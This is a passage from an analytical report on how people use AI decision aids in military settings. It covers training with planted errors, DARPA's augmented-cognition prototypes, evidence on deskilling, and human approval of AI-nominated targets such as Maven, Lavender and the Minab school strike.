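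Questioning AI advice will also lead people to reject some good advice. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are genuine, and an officer who would have approved them all now rejects 5 of the 10 mistakes and 10 of the genuine targets. She makes 15 errors instead of 10, but the questioning is still worthwhile if striking a wrong target is more than twice as bad as missing a genuine one. A force that counts only the mistakes it avoided will overrate the method. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, so an armed force should find out which error its officers tend to make before teaching them to object.

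If a colleague objects to every target in the same words, the officer can't use the objections to tell the targets apart and will soon stop listening. Questions about known weaknesses, such as whether the picture is cluttered, should do more to reduce discrimination loss.

### Training with planted errors

A crew may see too few errors from a good system to learn to recognize them. If the system errs once in 200 cases, an exercise with 200 cases will contain one error on average. Trainers can plant 20 more, let the crew decide, and then reveal which advice was wrong and how the crew could have noticed. This gives the crew the feedback that most experiments left out, without adding steps to a real engagement.

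The evidence that training helps people work with AI is mostly indirect. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites research in which people and AI were more likely to complement each other after training on the strengths and weaknesses of both. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance on a control task. Students in Skitka's experiment followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the two kinds of error, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they were not randomly assigned to their training.

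According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of medical diagnosis suggest that intervening while doctors are deciding improves accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Practice on realistic errors with immediate feedback may work better than a general lesson on bias, but researchers would have to compare the two to find out.

Crews can also draw the wrong lesson from planted errors. A crew that meets 21 errors in 200 cases may conclude that the system fails a tenth of the time and start rejecting sound advice. Many of the Australian cadets rejected sound advice after noticing one false label. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling crews the true failure rate and finishing with exercises that match it. They should also plant the kinds of error the system really makes, because practice at spotting absurd labels does little to prepare a crew for plausible ones. However, trainers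 can plant only the failures they know about, and an enemy will look for others.

### Which remedies survive strategic pressure

A Patriot crew with one minute to decide cannot wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice to appear. Answering before seeing the advice also takes time, so trainers could use exercises to identify people who habitually over-rely on AI and require only them to answer first. Doing so seemed to help such people in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.

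Pressure does not reliably make people more cautious about AI advice. Haduong and Smith expected it to force people to examine the advice more carefully, but their participants put little of their extra effort into doing so. People in a hurry may also not notice that they are relying on the AI more. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave an AI's estimates slightly more weight when working against a countdown, but their average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5.

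For crews at a console, the most promising remedies are those carried out beforehand. Crews can practise on planted errors, and engineers can design displays that make the decisive evidence quick to check. A staff with several hours to decide can do more. Clarke, the staff officer assessing a river crossing, could write down the two greatest dangers before she opens the language model, and a colleague could then argue the enemy's side.

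Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes it harder to learn, and wartime feedback is often one-sided as well. An officer who approves a strike may eventually learn who was in the building, but if she rejects it, she may never find out whether the target was genuine. Exercises can show her whether she was right in either case. They can't do the same for a head of government, because nobody can establish whether a rival would have attacked if the government had chosen differently. Her advisers could still check the system's smaller predictions, such as whether a division will leave its barracks by Friday. They would learn how far to trust its forecasts of troop movements, but not its advice on how to respond to them.

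Even well-designed cooperation between people and AI helps less when an opponent is deceptive. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts and giving people the parts on which the model had low confidence. On the questions hardest for the model, this raised people's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points in three sets, but did not raise it in three sets that tested whether they could detect deception. The researchers suspect that the split drew attention to the topic of a conversation and away from whether a speaker was deceptive. An intelligence staff that divides a report in the same way could check every fact and still miss that the enemy had arranged for them to find those facts.

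## Augmented cognition: systems that sense and adapt to the user's mental state

A watch officer tracking twenty aircraft usually gets the same alerts, in the same form, as one tracking two. Engineers who work on augmented cognition try to change that by building systems that estimate a user's mental state from signals in the body or brain and adapt the task or display to it.

Augmented cognition adapts the work to the user's mental state, whereas ordinary decision support responds only to the outside world. A Patriot display, for example, shows "hostile" whether the operator is fresh or exhausted. Drugs and electrical brain stimulation act on the person rather than the work. Augmented reality adds computer graphics to what someone sees and need not measure the viewer. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues,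 2022) describes Army software that shows a battlefield in three dimensions so that planners can check lines of sight. The paper also suggests tracking where soldiers look so that an AI can learn from what interests them. Augmented cognition would instead use such signals to help overloaded soldiers.

### The closed loop

Several sensors monitor Davies, a fictional watch officer on a warship. Electrodes on his scalp record his brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Lights and detectors on his forehead measure blood oxygen at the front of his brain, which changes as that region works harder. A camera measures his pupils, which widen with mental effort, and electrodes on his chest time his heartbeat. All these signals can change for other reasons. For example, pupils also respond to light, and Davies's heart speeds up when he climbs a ladder.

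A classifier trained on recordings of easy and hard work uses the signals to estimate how busy Davies is and with what. A rule then selects a response, such as delaying a message, turning a spoken message into text, or handing a task to automation. The system keeps measuring, and when his workload falls, it releases the message or gives the task back. Engineers call this a closed loop because each response changes the state that the sensors measure next.

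Suppose Davies is following two radio conversations when three routine reports and a missile warning arrive. Because he is already busy listening, the system shows the warning on his screen. It holds the reports until one of the conversations ends.

### Can sensors detect an overloaded operator?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an Augmented Cognition programme in the early 2000s. Its manager, Dylan Schmorrow, told the magazine Avionics (2005) that in the first 18 months the researchers had to prove they could build "gauges" of mental state. They finished this phase with a joint test in San Diego in March 2003, in which eleven research groups tried 20 gauges on eight people (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003, *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)*).

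The participants played a game in which they defended a convoy by identifying approaching aircraft, warning any that seemed threatening, and shooting down those that ignored the warning. The researchers varied the workload by changing how many aircraft appeared every 75 seconds (between 6 and 24), what share of them were hard to classify (a third or two-thirds), and whether participants also had to remember spoken reports about the ship. A working gauge should respond to at least one of these changes.

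Eleven of the 20 gauges passed. If none of them had worked, about three would have passed by chance, because each had three opportunities. So the gauges as a group clearly detected something, though some of the eleven may have passed by luck.

*Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, by St. John, Kobus and colleagues, also reports how consistently each gauge followed the number of aircraft, by counting the participants for whom the correlation was above 0.3. That is a modest standard, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation.

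| Signal | Participants for whom the gauge met the standard |
|---|---|
| EEG measure of "executive load" | 100% |
| Mouse clicks | 100% |
| Blood oxygen, left and right forehead | 75% and 63% |
| Pupil size | 57% |
| Skin conductance (two gauges) | 0% and 17% |
| Time between heartbeats | 0% |

The EEG result comes from at most six people, because two of the eight never completed a session with that team. The mouse-click result may show little about players' mental state, since a player with more aircraft to handle has to click more.

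The heartbeat and skin gauges, which were meant to measure arousal, did not detect any of the three changes. St. John and colleagues point out that mistakes in the game had no serious consequences, so the gauges might respond better to real danger. But they add that trained pilots can be highly aroused while landing on an aircraft carrier and still perform well. So even an accurate measure of fear might not show whether an officer needs help.

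### Four prototypes

The 2003 experiment measured workload but did not respond to it. In the programme's second phase, four companies built systems that both sensed the user's mental state and adapted to it. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006) report the results in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*. One of the systems was Honeywell's message scheduler for infantry, which Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2004) had introduced in *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State*.

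| Company and user | Response to high workload | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell: infantry soldier | Send low-priority messages to a tablet for later | 100% in understanding messages |
| Honeywell: infantry soldier | Show the route through a vibrating belt | 380% in avoiding the enemy |
| DaimlerChrysler: driver of an armoured vehicle | Switch a task between sound and screen, or delay it | 108% when hearing was overloaded, 72% when sight was |
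| Lockheed Martin: coordinator of Tomahawk missile strikes | Hold non-critical alerts | 642% in redirecting missiles |
| Boeing: controller of several armed drones | Fade the map's background and add cues | 241% in bombs on target |

These percentages are hard to interpret. Morrison and colleagues describe Boeing's 241 per cent improvement as an increase of "nearly two and a half times", so some of the figures may be ratios instead of increases. Even if Lockheed Martin's figure is a ratio, its operators successfully redirected no more than about one in six missiles without the system, assuming the score was the share of missiles redirected. Such a low starting score would have left a lot of room for improvement.

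The samples were also small. Lockheed Martin tested 15 volunteers, DaimlerChrysler five and Boeing three. Boeing's results are statistically significant, but the test used six pairs of scores, so each person seems to have contributed two. With one pair per person, the test could not have given a significant result, however much the three people improved.

A more basic problem is that the companies compared how the same people performed with the whole system and without it. A strike coordinator might have done just as well with a system that had no sensors and simply held back alerts whenever many were waiting. Morrison and colleagues concede that in several cases they could not tell whether performance improved because of well-timed help or because of better automation and displays.

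The classifiers' high accuracy does not show whether the sensors add anything. Lockheed Martin's classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the company judged it against busy periods written into the simulation. A program that counted unanswered alerts could probably have found many of those periods too. To test this, researchers could time delays by brain signals for one group of operators and by the number of alerts waiting for another. If both groups did equally well, the sensors would be unnecessary.

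The equipment was also awkward to use. Putting on the sensors took about an hour, and calibrating them took another 10 to 45 minutes for each test run. For roughly one participant in five, the relevant brain signals fell outside the standard frequency range. The signals also seemed to drift during sessions of 40 minutes to three hours, which could be a problem on a long watch. Muscle movement interfered with the readings, a particular difficulty for soldiers on foot.

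According to AFCEA, an association for specialists in military communications, the Army later shifted its attention from operations to training. Soldiers wore the sensors in exercises, and their leaders compared the readings with video afterwards. Before the Army could use the technology in the field, experts still had to decide whether the readings were good enough to make commanders change how they communicated with their team leaders.

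### Using brain signals to filter alarms

A brain-computer interface lets a machine use brain signals as input. DARPA funded one in its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a programme it began in 2008 to help soldiers spot distant threats. A 120-megapixel camera scanned the landscape, and software selected images of anything suspicious. A soldier wearing an EEG cap then viewed about ten of these images per second. The system checked the EEG for the P300, a brain response that occurs when a person notices something significant or unexpected, and used it to determine which images should trigger an alarm.

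DARPA announced the results in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), carried by Phys.org. The camera and software raised 810 false alarms per hour without a human viewer. When a person wearing the cap viewed the images, false alarms fell to five per hour, out of 2,304 "target events", and the system recognised 91 per cent of targets. DARPA says soldiers using existing equipment missed at least 47 per cent of targets.

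The developer's notice, HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)*, confirms a recognition rate above 90 per cent but gives no false-alarm figures. The evidence for the fall in false alarms from 810 to five is therefore DARPA's announcement.

The announcement leaves it unclear how much the brain signals contributed, because it compares software alone with software plus a person wearing the cap. A person who looked at the same images and pressed a button might also have rejected most of the false alarms, though probably more slowly. The announcement also does not give the number of viewers. In another notice, *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System*, HRL claims that the kit outperformed experts with binoculars in field tests, but it had not yet measured the operator's workload.

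The test was also far busier than most guard duty, with an event every 1.6 seconds. If a real post faced one threat per hour and the published rates still held, at most one alarm in about 800 would be genuine without the cap. With it, about 15 per cent would be genuine, since there would be five false alarms for every 0.91 true ones. That would be much better, but most alarms would still be false.

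At ten images per second, the viewer can give only a first reaction. Klein's research on fast expertise suggests that an experienced soldier's first reaction may be good, but an enemy can disguise a vehicle so that it does not trigger that reaction. If the viewer's brain does not respond to a picture, the system does not flag it, and perhaps nobody will look at it again.

*Researchers believe capturing, processing brainwaves will better enable Soldiers* (Lopez, 2015) reported that Army researchers also hoped to use viewers' brain signals to train computers to find threats in images. If the viewers tended to overlook a certain kind of camouflage, a computer trained this way might miss it too.

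### What the user does not see

When Davies's system holds back three routine reports, he avoids an interruption but doesn't know what is in them. Suppose they cover a fishing fleet that went home early, a coastal radar that shut down and a tanker that changed course. Each is unimportant by itself, but together they might suggest an attack. Davies could have noticed the pattern, but a system that ranks messages one at a time would miss it.

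An enemy could exploit this by sending a swarm of harmless boats towards the ship. This could raise Davies's workload and cause the system to hold back reports just when the enemy wanted him uninformed. He could then make an omission error because the system had withheld the relevant message.

The ranking matters even when no enemy interferes. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested during the gunfight that the approaching contact might be an airliner. If he had sent this as a text message without marking it urgent, a scheduler might have delayed it until after the captain fired.

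The system can also be wrong about the user's mental state. Suppose Davies is overloaded for 24 minutes of a four-hour watch, and the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time whether he is overloaded or not. It will detect about 22 of the 24 overloaded minutes, but it will also label about 22 of the other 216 minutes as overloaded. Davies could therefore easily have read messages during about half the time that the system holds them back.

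The delays are still worthwhile if they prevent more harm than they cause. Let *p* be the chance that Davies is really overloaded when the system holds a message, *c* the harm of interrupting him if he is, *r* the chance that the message is urgent, and *L* the harm of delaying an urgent message. If interrupting him at other times does no harm, holding the message is better when *p* × *c* is greater than *r* × *L*. In this example *p* is 0.5. If delaying an urgent message is 1,000 times as bad as interrupting an overloaded officer, the system should hold messages only if fewer than one in 2,000 of them is urgent.

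Boeing's designers reduced the risk of misreading by requiring two kinds of evidence. Their system intervened only when the sensors indicated a high workload and the simulation also showed, for example, a backlog of tasks. This should prevent many unnecessary delays, but it would not help an officer who has no backlog but is struggling to understand a single strange contact.

The designers also addressed the worry about hidden information. Schmorrow told Avionics that the system would simplify the map only temporarily and only when necessary, because the missing detail helps people understand the situation. Boeing's version put a fog over the map that only partly hid the background, and Honeywell's soldiers could read their deferred messages on the tablet. Delaying a message is safer than deleting it, provided the soldier reads it before it is out of date.

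Morrison and colleagues accept that timing matters. Honeywell's scheduler improved soldiers' situational awareness by 125 per cent on the team's measure, but the report warns that continuous use of such aids would reduce soldiers' awareness and knowledge of their surroundings. For example, a soldier who follows a vibrating belt may avoid the enemy but be lost when the belt stops working.

But using the aids only in short bursts means switching back and forth, which creates its own problems. Each time Davies's display returns to normal, he has to read the waiting messages and work out what has changed. Morrison and colleagues note that the conditions for starting an intervention usually differed from those for ending it, and warn that users who do not understand the logic could perform worse. If a sensor fails, the system may also start to behave differently without the user knowing why.

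Davies may also become complacent. After weeks of delayed messages that all turned out to be trivial, he could take a quiet screen to mean that nothing is happening. A counter of waiting messages, and a limit on how long the system may hold each one, would at least remind him that he is not seeing everything. Scores such as bombs on target or missiles redirected would not reveal this problem. Researchers would have to hide an important clue among routine messages and measure how long officers took to find it with and without the system.

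Some current proposals would have machines process more of the information before it reaches the commander. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose that machines observe and interpret events and carry out orders at machine speed. People would set the goals and limits and decide whether to use force. The proposal does not involve sensing the commander's mental state, and the essay reports no test of it. Murray and colleagues argue that people would remain in control because they would supervise the machines throughout. Even so, commanders would often decide using information that machines had already sorted and interpreted, and would need some way to see what the machines had left out.

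The DARPA experiments tested whether operators could handle more information in fast, well-defined tasks, such as driving, redirecting missiles and spotting targets. They did not test whether a commander understood an enemy's intentions better or whether a government made a wiser decision about using force. The sensors may be poorly suited to those problems because they estimate how hard someone is working, not whether that person is right. Workload may fall once someone has settled on the wrong answer. A president who has mistakenly concluded that a rival is bluffing may appear calm to the sensors, with attention to spare. The system would then let every message through, but the president might no longer weigh them seriously.

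## What long use does to skill and judgement

Suppose Davies works for two years with software that classifies aircraft, and an enemy jams it during a watch. He may not know what the aircraft around his ship have been doing, because the software was keeping track of them. Even if he knows, he may be slow at classifying them by hand because he is out of practice. A junior officer who joined after the software arrived may never have learned how.

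Davies could rebuild his picture of the sky in a few minutes and might recover his old speed with practice, but the junior officer would have to learn the job from the beginning.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described all of these problems among people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Automation removes the easy parts of a job and leaves people with whatever the designer could not automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Something unusual is probably wrong at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than average but has had less practice.

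Operators who run a plant by hand keep track of its current state and predict what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this understanding. Someone who has only been watching the automation and suddenly has to take over must act with very little of it.

She also argued that manual skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, because their successors would not have that experience. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace it.

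Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made it fail. Lower situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system worked. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had passively taken in the system's results instead of working things out themselves. The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to navigate, so people can lose track of a situation while their skill is intact.

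### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an expert skill comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

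The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The margin of error on this 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

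Chance may also explain some of the drop. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops, as they would if those rates had been unusually high by chance. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from the five female doctors, whose rate was far above the men's beforehand and the same as theirs afterwards.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors who are used to it do worse than normal when it is off. But a change in the patients would also explain why the later rates, with and without the software, were both lower than the earlier one.

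These doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. If AI did cause the drop, a more plausible reason is the researchers' suggestion that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences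 between patients.

The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a true fall to about 23 per cent. It barely excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, which itself has a wide margin of error. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. If AI temporarily makes people less attentive but does not damage their skill, the effect would appear in Poland and have faded in Norway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

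There is little evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI did better in later examinations than those taught conventionally. This counts against the worry that such trainees never acquire the skill, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

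### Learning with a language model

Most controlled experiments on language models concern people who are learning or practising something. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 participants. Some practised with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to every problem, then lost access to it without warning and had to answer three more problems alone. Others worked without AI throughout. All participants could skip problems.

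| Final problems | People analysed | Solved, after practice with AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after practice with AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but those in the AI group could stay in by copying the assistant's answers. The repeat experiment used a short test beforehand to decide who stayed, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

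The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker. In the repeat, the largest of the experiments, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance, though it was significant again in the reading experiment.

Participants without AI had just worked through 11 fraction problems themselves, while 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. The gap may therefore reflect missed practice more than the loss of skills people already had. Those who asked mainly for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. This does not show that hints protect people's skills, because the results also suggest that abler people chose to use the assistant less. Participants who had it but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, well above the group who never had it.

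Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes. A few studies waited longer, with conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a study of 120 people by Barcaui, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But Contractor and Reyes found, in a study of 211 people, that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained after a week. In a writing experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill.

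Fan argues that the results depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves. That fits the cases above and what Bainbridge wrote about practice, though no experiment has directly assigned people to think more or less. Someone who regularly slips into cognitive surrender would miss practice in each session. This applies more to the junior officer than to Davies, who learned his job before the software arrived.

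### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the worry about lost skills to ethics. Her argument for moral deskilling, applied to decision aids, has three premises:

- Moral judgement is a skill.
- People acquire and keep skills by practising them.
- Decision aids take away the practice.

If these are true, an officer who relies on such aids for years will become worse at deciding whom it is right to attack.

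Moral judgement looks like a skill in some ways. An officer who reviews a proposed strike has to notice washing on a line, or remember that a school closes at two o'clock, and someone who has reviewed many strikes may notice such things faster. Klein's fire commanders learned to recognise situations in a similar way, but they could see whether the fire went out. Officers who approve strikes seldom get such clear feedback, and people disagree about which civilian losses are acceptable even when they know the facts. Practice without correction may make an officer quicker and more confident without improving her judgement, and it could make her callous. Other parts of moral judgement, such as the willingness to refuse an order, may depend more on character than on practice.

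There is reasonable evidence that people get worse at controlling an industrial plant by hand when they stop practising, but the evidence that doctors get worse at finding adenomas is mixed. None of the experiments described above measured moral judgement before and after long use of an aid, so the claim that moral judgement fades in the same way is an analogy.

Whether an aid deprives people of practice depends on which part of the work it takes over. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that AI could handle technical detail and leave people more time for higher-level choices, such as making sure that an attack complies with the laws of war. An officer who no longer spends an hour matching coordinates could spend it checking who lives near the target.

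Bainbridge cites a study of pilots by Johannsen and Rouse that gives this idea some support. When something went wrong with the aircraft, pilots reported more planning with an autopilot than without one, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. When conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, they reported less planning with an autopilot, presumably because it was dealing with the problem. By analogy, software that finds coordinates might free an officer to think about civilians, while software that estimates civilian harm might lead her to think about them less.

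The time saved may also go to handling more targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that pressure to find more targets grows as a conflict goes on. If a commander responds to faster analysis by asking for twice as many targets, officers will have no more time for each. Technical detail is also hard to separate from moral detail. An officer studying film to identify a vehicle might see a child's bicycle beside it, but she will miss the bicycle if she only reads the AI's label.

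So the argument is strongest for aids that weigh moral considerations for officers or replace the close observation that helps them notice civilians, and much weaker for aids that take over arithmetic.

### When the machine is jammed

Losing a skill is sometimes acceptable. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because the computer is less likely to make a mistake. But the Navy does not expect an enemy to switch off that computer during a launch, whereas an air-defence officer has to expect interference.

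Brown, the invented officer, classified 70 aircraft in 100 correctly on his own and 84 with the system. Suppose that after years of using it he would get only 60 right alone. Compared with his original 70, he then gets 14 more right when the system works and 10 fewer when it does not, so he does better overall unless it is down more than 58 per cent of the time. But an enemy who can jam the system will attack while it is jammed. If mistakes during an outage are five times as harmful as others, the system does more harm than good once it is down more than 22 per cent of the time.

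Jamming resembles the Polish arrangement more than the Norwegian one, because the operator loses a machine that he used yesterday and expects to use tomorrow. If the Polish drop was a lapse of attention caused by AI, a crew could suffer the same lapse in its first hour without the machine, even if its skills would hold up over a month. The crew would also be out of the loop and, like the watch on the Gettysburg, might not know that the machine had failed.

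Real engagements are too rare to keep a crew in practice, so most of its skill must come from exercises. Armed forces have an advantage over hospitals here, because they can decide how often crews train with the machine off. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or time in a simulator where that is impractical. She also saw that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so seldom have to step in, and that this expense might lead an organisation to neglect it.

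Little is publicly known about whether armed forces check for these effects. Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon is taking steps to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even to monitor how the tools affect them. The former official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, has acknowledged the risk. He said that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and must remain able to criticise what it shows them. This is one press report, and an armed force could be keeping its results secret.

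An armed force could not detect a loss of skill from records of how people use a system. Fan makes this point about commercial AI, where companies can see what people produce with it but not what they could do without it. A targeting staff could approve more targets every month while its members became steadily worse at judging targets unaided. To detect that decline, the force would have to test people without the system, both before it arrives and at intervals afterwards, and compare them with a unit that has not yet received it. The force can no longer make that comparison once every unit has the system.

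## Human approval of AI-generated targets

Officers who approve air strikes often judge targets that software has already found, ranked and described. American forces call the whole process, from detecting a target to destroying it, the kill chain. The process has a human in the loop if a person must approve each strike before anyone fires. The usefulness of that approval depends on what the person can still find out and change.

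### From sensor to strike

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, follow an imagined target through such a system.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts | Analysts set the task |
| Nominating | Ranks possible targets, with sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each | An analyst picks one |
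| Planning | Matches available aircraft and weapons to the target, and revises the options if it is about to move | The analyst asks for options |
| Approving | Updates the estimate of civilian harm | A commander decides, with a military lawyer's advice |

The commander makes the final decision, but by then an analyst has picked the target from the software's list. A commander who sees three ways to strike a building may also not consider leaving it alone.

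The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the main American system of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven now combines satellite images with other intelligence and offers commanders options for striking a target. Users could also ask it questions in ordinary language through Anthropic's Claude. By April 2026 the Pentagon was looking for a replacement for Claude, after Anthropic demanded that nobody use it for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens.

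Even a correct detection can lead to a disputed strike. In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the Islamic State leader's compound in Syria, Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The commander on the ground called in an attack, which killed two men. A third man lost his arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the men as farm labourers on their way home, though the American military rejected the survivor's claim. In this account, people had to judge whether the vehicle was hostile, but they would not have been considering it without the software.

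American forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said AI had helped to reduce the time for some work from hours or days to seconds. Nobody has published how many of the targets struck Maven's software first suggested. At least one of them, a school, was already in a military database.

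### The dispute over Lavender

Israel has used two AI systems to identify targets during the war in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

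The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides agree that the software exists and that people checked its output. They disagree about what it produced and how much checking took place. Records of what each officer opened before approving a target could settle the question of how much they checked, but the military has not published any.

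Much of Abraham's own reporting fits Kahn and colleagues' view that the approvals reflected a level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. His sources said the army let officers rely on Lavender's list after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. They also said that, early in the war, the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

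If those accounts are true, commanders had made the hardest decisions before any officer looked at a name. They had accepted that about one in ten people on the list would be there by mistake, and had decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. A 20-second check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man wrongly labeled a militant. Even an officer free of automation bias could not have caught that second error, because he had no evidence to weigh against the label.

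Some later reports have misstated Lavender's error rate. Abraham's sources meant that about one in ten of the people on the list did not belong there. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls this a "10% false positive rate", which would normally mean that Lavender wrongly marked one in ten of all the people who were not militants. In a population of about two million, that would be some 200,000 people, far more than the whole list.

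Operators' psychology may still have mattered. An officer who approved a target because the system had marked it, despite seeing evidence against it, would have shown automation bias under any policy. But the Israeli personnel in the experiments described earlier were more reluctant to approve an AI's targets than a human's, so the rules officers worked under seem a stronger explanation than a general habit of deferring to machines.

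### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified the missile from its fragments as a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Commercial satellite images show a wall separating the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017 and play markings on the ground by 2018.

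The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day. The finding is not a criminal conviction and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

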